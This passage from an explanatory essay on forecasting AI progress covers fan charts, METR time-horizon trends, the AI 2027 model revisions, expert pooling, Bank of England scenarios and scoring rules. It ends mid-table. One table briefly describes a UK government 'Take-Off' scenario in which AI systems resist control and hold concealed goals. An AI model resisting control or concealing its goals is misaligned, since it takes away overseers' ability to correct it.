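The numbers themselves are much harder to transfer to AI. All 53 series measure costs, and Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the technologies as chemicals. There is no obvious way to convert an error in log cost into an error in a time horizon. They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than half in an average year, and its $K$ of 0.83 was more than five times that of solar panels. METR's time horizons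 have been doubling several times a year, so an AI forecaster who used the volatility of a typical technology would probably make the fan too narrow.

The sample also leaves out some failures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1970s would not have known which technologies to drop. The pooled errors do include technologies whose trends changed partway through, but they probably still understate the risk that progress stops. For AI there may also be the opposite risk, that progress speeds up, because AI increasingly helps with the research that improves it. No technology in the sample, except perhaps computer hardware, contributes to its own improvement in this way.

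A second method of extrapolation is a limited check on the first, because both can err in the same way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasters can also extrapolate by date or by the computing power used in training. The two forecasts may agree only because both assume that the same past trend will continue.

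### A fan from a fitted trend

Most AI forecasters start instead from data on AI. Suppose that the best model has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, and that horizons grow by 2.5 doublings a year, or one every 4.8 months. The forecaster is unsure of this growth rate and gives it a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings a year. After one year the median is $27 \times 2^{2.5}$, or about 153 hours. The ends of an 80% range lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so they are

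$$27 \times 2^{\,2.5 \,\pm\, 1.28 \times 0.6} \approx 90 \text{ and } 260 \text{ hours.}$$

If the growth rate is too high in the first year, it is too high in the second year as well, so the error in doublings grows in proportion to time. After two years the median is 864 hours and the range is

$$27 \times 2^{\,2 \times (2.5 \,\pm\, 1.28 \times 0.6)} \approx 300 \text{ and } 2{,}500 \text{ hours.}$$

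The standard deviation of 0.6 could instead describe independent shocks to each year's growth, with the average growth rate known. Good and bad years would then partly cancel, and the two-year range would be 410 to 1,840 hours. Farmer and Lafond's formula makes the same distinction between misjudged drift and accumulated shocks, and a fan chart should have a note saying which of these it includes.

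So far the fan leaves out the error in the 27-hour starting estimate. The top of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about eleven times its bottom, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If the starting estimate is equally uncertain and its error is independent of the error in the growth rate, the variances add, and the range becomes 60 to 400 hours after one year and 230 to 3,300 after two. The uncertainty in the starting point matters most at first, and the uncertainty in the growth rate matters more as time passes.

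Both versions also assume that the growth rate, whatever it is, stays constant. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more:

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth rate, 80% range | 90 to 260 hours | 300 to 2,500 hours |
| Uncertain growth rate and starting point, 80% range | 60 to 400 hours | 230 to 3,300 hours |
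| Each doubling takes 10% less time, single path | 180 hours | 2,600 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time, single path | 140 hours | 520 hours |

After one year, the accelerating and decelerating paths are both close to the original median. After two years, the different shape of its curve alone has taken the accelerating path outside the original 80% range. That path reaches infinity after four years, because all its future doublings together take $4.8/0.1 = 48$ months.

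Past data are little help in choosing the curve. A statistical reanalysis posted on an online forum, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results, and all four fitted about equally well. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. If ability follows a quadratic curve, growth accelerates. The other two shapes were a flexible power law and an S-curve that levels off.

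The straight line, the quadratic curve and the S-curve gave very different forecasts. One milestone was a time horizon of 125 years of human work, a possible threshold for fully automating coding. The 95% range for reaching it was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic curve. The average dates, July 2032 and December 2029 respectively, are 31 months apart, more than the width of the straight line's range. With the S-curve, horizons almost never reached even one month.

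So neither range can serve as a forecast on its own. Someone who thought the straight line and the quadratic equally likely would need a 95% range from roughly autumn 2028 to summer 2033. Someone who gave the S-curve a one-in-four chance would have no upper end to report, because the chance of never reaching the milestone would be too large. The probabilities assigned to the curves have to come from outside the data. As the post's author writes, "Your priors rule here." A reader suggested that METR's older results, from 2019 onward, would rule out some of the curves. The author added them, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

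Even a combined range would be too narrow, because the reanalysis treats METR's rough human completion times as known exactly.

The reanalysis also shows how much of the 0.6 used above is judgement. Its straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. That is 2.4 to 3.2 doublings a year, or a standard deviation of about 0.2. Using 0.2 in the worked example would narrow the two-year range to about 580 to 1,290 hours. Using 0.6 adds a large allowance for a possible change in the trend. That seems wise, but the fitted trend can't determine how large the allowance should be.

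### Simulations and errors in the model

A forecaster with many uncertain quantities can combine them by simulation. A computer draws a value for each one from a range the forecaster has chosen, calculates when the milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the dates gives the probability range. This handles combinations that are awkward to calculate by hand, such as an uncertain growth rate with an uncertain threshold. But every run uses the same equations, so a mistake in them shifts the whole distribution without necessarily widening it.

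One of the best-known examples accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman at coding in 2027. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published forecasts of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* outlines how the group made these forecasts. The simpler of two models extended METR's trend in 80% time horizons until they reached the length judged sufficient for a superhuman coder, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

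In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of these models. titotal objected that they lacked strong support from either theory or data, and that many curves fit METR's results but lead to quite different dates. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it did not reproduce the past well, and argued that it gave too much weight to accelerating growth in time horizons.

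The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. It still defended acceleration, and said it should have given acceleration more than the original 45% weight. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. It also expects long tasks to share many skills, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks might take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

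This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually accelerate if AI overtakes people at everything. But it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be, and a forecast for the next few years depends on both.

The AI Futures Project fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones. The corrections moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. One programming error accounted for nine months of the delay. The group fairly argued that the alternative to a flawed model is "vibes", meaning unaided intuition, and that publishing a model lets others find the mistakes. But the original probability range made no allowance for mistakes of this size.

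A larger revision followed in December 2025, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With every input at its median, the April model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later. The group broke down the five-year shift, which is the fairer comparison because the new model also has accelerating time horizons:

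| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit on progress | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements of time horizons, which had grown more slowly at the 80% success rate than the group expected. At least three years came from changes to the model. The April version unintentionally assumed that improvements in software never get harder to find. It also used a faulty formula for how much AI would help researchers before it became superhuman, and fixing this partly overlaps with the earlier corrections.

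The new model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model. This gap shows how much a simulated range can depend on the equations, though it doesn't show that the new model is right. A forecaster could allow for this by running several models with different structures, or by widening the final range to reflect how far similar models' forecasts have moved in the past.

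One of the group's forecasters made such an adjustment by hand. With that forecaster's own inputs, replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models brought it back to 2030. The forecaster kept the model's median but widened the simulation's range by making both very early and very late dates more likely, and gave a 6% chance that there will still be no AGI in 2050.

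### Asking experts for ranges

Instead of adjusting a model, a forecaster can ask experts for the whole distribution. People rarely have one ready, so researchers ask for a few quantiles. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel whose members usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for each date. The researchers supply past data and detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and they offer prizes for accuracy.

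The researchers then fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers. They use a Beta distribution for percentages, which have limits at both ends, and a Gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as an amount of money that can't fall below zero. Because they never ask for the 10% and 90% quantiles, the ends of any 80% range depend partly on the choice of distribution, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the tails may be less reliable. A survey meant for a fan chart with 80% bands should ask for those two quantiles directly.

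The next step is to combine the individual distributions, and the choice of method can greatly change the width of the range. Suppose two experts forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI. One gives an 80% range of 10% to 20%, the other gives 30% to 40%, and both forecasts are bell curves. Averaging their quantiles produces an 80% range of 20% to 30%, but each expert thinks there is only about a 10% chance that the outcome will fall there.

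Averaging the two experts' probabilities instead gives a range more than two and a half times as wide. For each value, this method averages the chances the experts give to an outcome below it. The combined chance reaches 10% at a value of about 12% and 90% at about 38%, so the 80% range runs from about 12% to 38%. Averaging probabilities includes both the width of the individual ranges and the disagreement about where their centres lie, whereas averaging quantiles keeps only the typical width.

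LEAP averages probabilities to produce what it calls a pooled distribution. Its variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' variances} + \text{variance of the experts' means}$$

In the two-expert example, the individual variances average about 15 and the variance of the means is 100, so disagreement makes up 87% of the total variance. For LEAP's experts, disagreement accounted for an average of 51% of the variance across the questions that asked for quantiles, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

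LEAP's question about US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 shows how this affects a chart. The median expert forecast was 18%. These are three ways of reporting the spread around it:

| Range | Interval | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | Disagreement only |
| Medians of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles | 9% to 28% | Roughly one expert's own uncertainty |
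| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both |

Only the pooled range is a probability range for the outcome, and it is about 44% wider than the range built from the experts' typical quantiles. Some of LEAP's charts look like fan charts, with bands that widen towards 2030 or 2040, but the bands show only how much the experts' medians differ. Murphy and colleagues state in the captions that the bands are not confidence intervals, but a reader used to central banks' charts could easily miss this.

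The pooled distribution for working hours also widens for later dates, as a fan chart should. Its standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The share of this spread that comes from the experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. Experts are therefore less sure of their own answers for later dates, but the disagreement among them grows faster than their own uncertainty.

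Economists have long treated the two kinds of spread separately. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, measured both in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that the forecasters differed substantially in how uncertain they were. For AI, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting both. In the survey it discusses, the median expert gave a 20% chance that it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%, a spread that a single curve passing through 20% would not show.

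A pooled range that includes disagreement can still have the wrong width. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging the probabilities of several calibrated forecasters produces an uncalibrated forecast. The pooled range tends to be too wide, because each forecaster's range already allows for what that person doesn't know, and pooling adds the differences between forecasters. Even if every expert were perfectly calibrated, LEAP's pooled ranges would probably contain too many of the outcomes.

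But experts are rarely that well calibrated. Reifschneider and Tulip noted that experts' own ranges tend to be too narrow. The extra width from disagreement may offset some of that overconfidence, so pooling probabilities looks like the safer choice for AI. However, nothing in the method makes the two effects cancel, so how much it offsets is a matter of luck.

Pooling also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Experts who read the same research and talk to one another can all make the same mistake, so a narrow spread between their forecasts doesn't mean the forecasts are accurate.

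Judgement and trend-fitting can also give very different central forecasts. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts knew that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The 4.3-month doubling time from the reanalysis of METR's data would have given about 5.8 hours. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, or they may have been cautious. A fan centred on either number would need to be wide enough to include the other.

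## Whether fan charts or scenarios show uncertainty better

For almost thirty years, the Bank of England used fan charts to show the ranges in its forecasts. It then turned towards scenarios, which describe a possible course of events and usually come without a probability. The UK government has also chosen scenarios to describe the future of AI. The Bank's change led to an open disagreement among its officials and to experiments on what people learn from different charts. Both are useful to anyone deciding how to present a forecast of AI progress.

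### Bernanke's objections

The Bank of England's governing body commissioned Ben Bernanke's review in July 2023, after the Bank and many other central banks had failed to foresee a lasting rise in inflation. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks' forecasts had worsened about as much. He still recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts. He thought they had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and attracted little public attention.

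The Bank based the width of the bands on both past errors and judgement, which lends some support to the first objection. By the time of the review, the Bank also assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, even when the committee did not consider that path likely. In those cases, the bands showed how probable each inflation rate would be in circumstances the committee didn't expect.

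Bernanke still wanted the Bank to describe uncertainty, and proposed that each quarterly report include the Bank's record of forecast errors, an analysis of recent misses and a discussion of the main risks. A reader could use the error record to work out a rough band, much as the Federal Reserve does, so he objected more to the Bank's chart than to measuring uncertainty from past errors.

He also wanted the Bank to publish scenarios next to its central forecast. A scenario can show what would happen to inflation if energy prices were 20% higher than expected, and how the Bank would respond. A fan chart might show a 10% chance that inflation exceeds 4%, but it can't show whether expensive energy or rapid wage growth would cause it, and the two might require different interest rates.

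### Three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. In April 2026 it went further than he had advised. A conflict in the Middle East had driven up oil and gas prices, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 set out three scenarios for the next three years without calling any of them a central projection:

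| Scenario | Oil price per barrel | Knock-on effects on wages and prices | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | None | Peaks at just over 3½%, ends a little below 2% |
| B | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Modest | Peaks at just over 3½%, ends close to 2% |
| C | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 | Strong and persistent | Peaks at over 6%, ends at about 2½% |

The Bank dropped this format after one report. The July 2026 report again had a central projection, which the committee judged to be "a reasonable baseline", along with a milder scenario and an adverse one. The November 2026 report also had a central projection and two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and the other with weaker demand. Combining a central projection with scenarios is much closer to what Bernanke had proposed.

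By November, energy prices had risen again, and the Bank's central projection was for inflation of around 5% in mid-2027. That is well above the peak in April's Scenarios A and B but below the peak in C. The three were so far apart that most outcomes would have fallen between them. The Bank had not attached probabilities to the scenarios, so nobody can tell whether 5% should have come as a surprise.

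### The argument inside the Bank

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, defended the central forecast and the fan chart in a June speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution or replace a view of what is most likely to happen. The Bank's staff need a central case because they build each scenario by changing something in it. Taylor added that the uncertainty around that case remains whether or not the Bank draws a fan chart.

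Taylor then showed that the central projection, which the April report had left out, would have run between Scenarios A and B under the Bank's usual assumptions. Scenario C was much more extreme, since Bank staff had put its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. But the three lines looked equally important on the chart. Taylor cited a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people tend to take the middle of three scenarios as the central one. In this case they would have picked B, which was more inflationary than the projection the Bank would normally have published.

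The scenarios also changed two things at once. Each combined one of three energy price paths with one of three strengths of knock-on effects, and the Bank published only three of the nine possible combinations. A reader comparing scenarios B and C could not tell how much of the extra inflation came from energy and how much from wages. Taylor accepted that the old fan charts had been poorly made in some respects, and suggested that the Bank give some guidance on the probability of each scenario.

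Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, was more concerned about the effect on the committee. He said scenarios had encouraged members to look for one that matched their own view, to some extent at the expense of a collective view, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). A committee that has to publish a single forecast must settle some of its differences first. But in another speech that year, Pill argued that scenarios can help a central bank find a policy that works reasonably well in many different circumstances. Some former committee members went further, telling the trade publication Central Banking that scenarios were still the best approach in such uncertain times (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*).

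Pill's problem has a partial solution, because people can produce a joint distribution without agreeing. LEAP's researchers average the probabilities of experts who disagree widely. The Bank's committee members already give their views on the scenarios in the published minutes, and if each member also gave a probability for every scenario, the Bank could average those too. The averages would show the public how likely members thought each scenario was on average, although the committee would still lack a shared account of the economy.

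### What readers understood

Bernanke's claim that fan charts tell people little is one that researchers can test. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, did so with 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person looked at five forecasts of inflation in imaginary economies, each in a different format, and could earn a bonus for correct answers. There were six formats in all:

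| Format | What it showed | Public who found the most likely value | Public who read a probability correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | Most likely values only | 80% | No probability to read |
| Fan chart | 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 50% |
| Range | A 99% interval | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | Nine forecasters' best guesses | 78% | No probability to read |
| Box and whiskers | A 50% box with whiskers covering 99% | 74% | 42% |
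| Speedometer | A dial with a probability for each zone | 86% | 42% |

The small differences in how many people found the most likely value could be due to chance, but the differences in reading probabilities are large. The public found the single line easiest to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the fan chart and 3.3 for the speedometer. But the single line misled many people. Half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell how much uncertainty it showed, and the rest generally thought it showed little.

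McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart did best overall. That is fair if popularity counts, but the speedometer scored slightly higher on their combined measures of accuracy. The formats also displayed different probabilities, with a 90% band in one and a 99% interval in another, so their results may differ for reasons other than how the forecast was drawn. About 80% of the experts could read a probability from the fan chart, but only half of the public could, even though the text above it explained what the bands meant.

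Each dot in the dot plot was one forecaster's best guess, so the plot showed how much the forecasters disagreed, not how uncertain the outcome was. Many people, including some of the experts, took it to mean that there was little uncertainty. When asked for a probability, over three quarters of the public gave a specific one, although neither the dot plot nor the single line contained the information needed to do so. Readers probably misunderstand the bands in some of LEAP's charts in a similar way.

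The second experiment, with 1,600 British participants, tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. Participants saw twelve years of inflation in an imaginary economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and forecast the next three years themselves. They then saw the bank's new forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly assigned amount. Finally, they saw an updated forecast from the bank. They could revise their own forecasts after each of these three steps.

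The researchers measured how far people's forecasts for the third year were from the central bank's. This measures how much people relied on the bank, and only indirectly how much they trusted it. At the start, 65% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the bank's. That share rose to 90% once people saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

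Before the miss, people who saw only a line were slightly closer to the central bank's forecast than people who saw a fan chart, by 0.03 percentage points on average. The fan chart did better after misses that took inflation further from where the bank expected it to be in the third year. Across all such misses, people who had seen a fan chart were 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than people who had seen a line. The gap was 0.12 points after large misses of this kind, and 0.25 points after large ones that raised inflation. McMahon and colleagues call this an "insurance policy" for the bank's reputation.

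The fan chart offered only limited protection. Averaged over all misses, including favorable ones, it made no clear difference. After the central bank published its updated forecast, the fan chart's remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fan charts also made people a little less overconfident. Participants chose a range they thought would "almost certainly" contain inflation. Most chose one narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates, although the payment scheme partly encouraged this by rewarding narrow ranges. Among people who saw only a line, the range averaged about 0.8 times the width of that middle half. A fan chart with a 90% band raised this to about 0.9, while one with a 70% band had no clear effect. For a bell curve, a 99% range is 3.8 times as wide as the middle half, so even the wider fan chart corrected only a small part of the overconfidence.

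These experiments weaken Bernanke's second objection, because many people learned something from a fan chart that they could not have learned from a single line. They have less bearing on his third, because the participants were paid to study the charts and might never look at one otherwise. McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, so the experiments also don't show that fan charts are better than scenarios. The fan charts in the second experiment were perfectly calibrated, because the researchers had generated the economy themselves. An AI forecaster can't promise perfect calibration, and a band that is much too narrow might damage a forecaster's reputation more than a single line would.

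### What other central banks do

Most central banks have kept the fan chart. In *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements examined the publications of 25 central banks. Almost 75% published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. About 45% published scenarios, up from about 25% before the Covid-19 pandemic, and almost 70% described the main risks in words. Many banks therefore use more than one method. Norway's central bank now opens its report with single-line forecasts and puts the fan charts near the end, with a discussion of past errors.

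The same article explains why scenarios have become more popular. In 2020, the economic outlook depended heavily on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive soon, and a fan centred on the average of the two cases would have been a poor guide to either. But the choice of scenarios can also mislead readers. Central banks rarely publish more than one or two at a time, which draws attention away from other risks that may matter just as much. They also have to decide how severe to make each scenario, because a mild one tells readers little new and a severe one may seem too unlikely to matter.

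### The UK government's AI scenarios

AI forecasters also face large questions that could go one way or another, such as whether progress will slow or accelerate. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for testing their policies. They follow three trajectories for AI capabilities:

| Trajectory by 2030 | Scenario | Main features |
|---|---|---|
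| Progress slows; AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited use, few job losses, most harms under control |
| | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Progress continues; AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | An economic boom, with people still supervising most work |
| | Transformation Economy | Rapid automation and widespread job losses |
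| Progress takes off; AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Rapid growth, an arms race and AI systems that resist control |

The scenarios combine six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. For an earlier set, which they began in 2023, they used five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. This kind of procedure finds scenarios that differ from one another, but not necessarily the most probable ones.

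The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It argues that AI involves "deep uncertainty", in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve this. It also notes that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will mix elements of several or move from one to another. The scenarios leave out any response from the UK government so that officials can use them to compare responses.

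These are sensible choices for a planning exercise. An official who wants to know whether a benefits system could cope with sudden job losses needs a detailed and plausible story more than a probability. But the office still makes some judgements about likelihood. It expects AI systems to become more autonomous by 2030 and a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced models. Even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than in 2026, so none of the five scenarios covers progress stopping almost at once. Leaving out an outcome can make readers think it is very unlikely, without anyone having to defend that view.

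### Whether a scenario needs a probability

People who argue from deep uncertainty are right that a list of scenarios will probably miss something, but a forecaster can still give probabilities. For example, the listed scenarios could get a total of 85%, leaving 15% for "none of these". If outcomes fall outside such lists much more than 15% of the time, the forecaster learns that the lists are too narrow.

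Decisions also imply probabilities even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if AI progress takes off, but would otherwise be useless. Judged by average costs and benefits, it is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. A minister who rejects it as poor value is acting as if the chance is below 5%. If the minister published an estimate, other people could at least dispute it.

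The strongest reason to publish probabilities is that nobody can score a forecast without them. The Government Office for Science's scenarios include both a slowdown and a takeoff in AI progress by 2030, so either outcome would match one of them. The same was true of the Bank's scenarios in April. A forecast that gave a slowdown an 80% chance would score poorly if progress didn't slow.

But a set of scenarios for 2030 can be checked against only one outcome, which is little evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. The Bank publishes new projections every quarter, so it could build up a record within a few years. AI forecasters would have to attach probabilities to many scenarios, or to many specific events within them, for a score to be informative.

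Scenario writers would also have to define their scenarios clearly enough for people to judge whether they happened. In the Take-Off scenario, the United States controls the leading AI systems, China is close behind, and the systems have concealed goals. Each extra detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If a story has four elements, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 6%. It is therefore better to assign probabilities to broad categories, such as the three trajectories, and use the detailed stories as illustrations. Even the broad categories need sharper boundaries, because people could argue for years about whether AI outperforms humans at a "minority" of cognitive tasks.

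### Combining scenarios with ranges

A forecaster who has separate categories can give each one a probability and its own range. If scenario $k$ has probability $p_k$ and density forecast $f_k(x)$, the overall density forecast is

$$f(x) = \sum_k p_k f_k(x), \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1.$$

Suppose we forecast the best model's time horizon two years from now, starting from 27 hours as in the earlier fitted-trend example. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that progress continues at 2.5 doublings a year, which gives five doublings and a median of 864 hours, and a 40% chance that it slows sharply to one doubling in two years, which gives a median of 54 hours. Within each scenario, the number of doublings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation is smaller than in the earlier example because the slowdown now has its own scenario.

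The combined distribution has one peak near 54 hours and another near 864. Its average is 3.4 doublings, and its variance is

$$\underbrace{0.8^2}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.6 \times (5-1)^2}_{\text{between scenarios}} = 0.64 + 3.84 = 4.48,$$

so the choice of scenario accounts for 86% of the uncertainty. A forecaster could replace the two peaks with a single bell curve that has the same average and variance, but the resulting fan would be darkest at about 285 hours, in the valley between them. It would give an 18% chance of a time horizon between 153 and 305 hours. The real chance under this forecast is 3%.

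The central 80% range of the combined forecast, which has equal tails, runs from 37 to 1,480 hours and doesn't show that the middle is nearly empty. A chart is more informative if it shades the values with the highest density (measured here on the scale of doublings) until they hold 80% of the probability. This gives two bands, one from 29 to 100 hours with a 29% chance and another from about 390 to 1,900 hours with a 51% chance. Wallis's argument for equal tails is persuasive for a fan with one peak but doesn't apply to a forecast with two. In this case the Bank's old rule of following the density works better, as long as the chart states the probability of each band.

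The chart would start as an ordinary fan and split into two branches later. Two bell curves with equal weights and widths form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. After six months, the scenarios in the example would differ by only one doubling, which is about the size of the measurement error in a time horizon.

Bank of England staff tried a related method on the April scenarios in *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026). They turned each scenario into a density forecast, then found the weights that brought the combination closest to a reference distribution from another source. For inflation, the reference was a survey of firms' expectations, and Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost none. For interest rates, it was a distribution implied by options prices, and A and B together received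 three fifths of the weight and C two fifths. The combined distribution for interest rates had two peaks, because A and B implied similar rates and C implied much higher ones.

These weights measure how much each scenario helps to reproduce the reference distribution, not how likely the scenario is. Scenario C received a third or more of the weight, although options markets implied only about a one-in-twenty chance of energy prices higher than those it assumed. The method still needs a fan, since somebody has to supply the reference distribution. It is mainly useful for finding outcomes that the scenarios miss. By the researchers' measure, the scenarios covered only 41% of the upper part of the distribution for interest rates without C, and 94% with it. If the Government Office for Science put numbers on its five scenarios, researchers could compare them with LEAP's pooled forecasts in the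 same way.

Two peaks can also result from the choice of scenarios. The Bank published nothing between B and C in April, but Taylor's speech included a scenario with the energy prices of B and the stronger knock-on effects of C, which might have filled part of the gap. In November the Bank published a central projection for inflation of around 5%, between the peaks of B and C. AI progress could likewise slow a little instead of sharply. Before drawing a forecast with two branches, a forecaster should ask experts how likely the outcomes in between are, and leave a gap only if the experts consider those outcomes improbable.

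## How a range is scored once the outcome is known

The simplest way to score probability ranges is by coverage, the share of them that contain the actual outcome. But a forecaster can get perfect coverage by always giving an infinitely wide range, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out in *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast quantities. Requiring coverage to match the stated probability does little to fix this. Someone asked for ten 80% ranges could make eight so wide that they are certain to contain the outcome and two that are certain to miss it, and still get exactly 80% coverage. A useful score has to reward narrow ranges as well as hits, without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs.

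### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of the forecasting platform, applies this rule to forecasts of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer is 17%, which scores 0.72 on average. An answer of 5% averages 0.80, because it scores 0.95 whenever the die lands on another number, as it does five times in six.

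A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Write $S(F, y)$ for the penalty that a forecast $F$ receives when the outcome is $y$. The rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes the distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\,[S(Q, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\,[S(F, Y)] \quad \text{for every } F.$$

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the Brier score of 1950. For a yes-or-no question, this score is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For the die, the honest answer has an expected Brier score of 0.139, and the answer of 5% has 0.153. Lower is better for this score and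 all those that follow.

### From one quantile to a whole distribution

The building block for scoring ranges is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, it is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & y < q. \end{cases}$$

For a 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit if the outcome is above it and increases the penalty by 0.1 per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance when the forecaster thinks the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, which happens at the 90% quantile.

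For a central range from $l$ to $u$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, adding the quantile losses of its two ends and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the size of the miss multiplied by 4 for a 50% range, 10 for an 80% range and 40 for a 95% range, so the same miss adds a larger penalty when the forecaster claimed to be more confident.

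Take the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning their latest rate of sales scaled up to a full year. It came to $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reports on a survey that asked about it. Here are two invented 80% ranges, in billions of dollars:

| Range | Width | Penalty for the miss | Interval score |
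|---|---|---|---|
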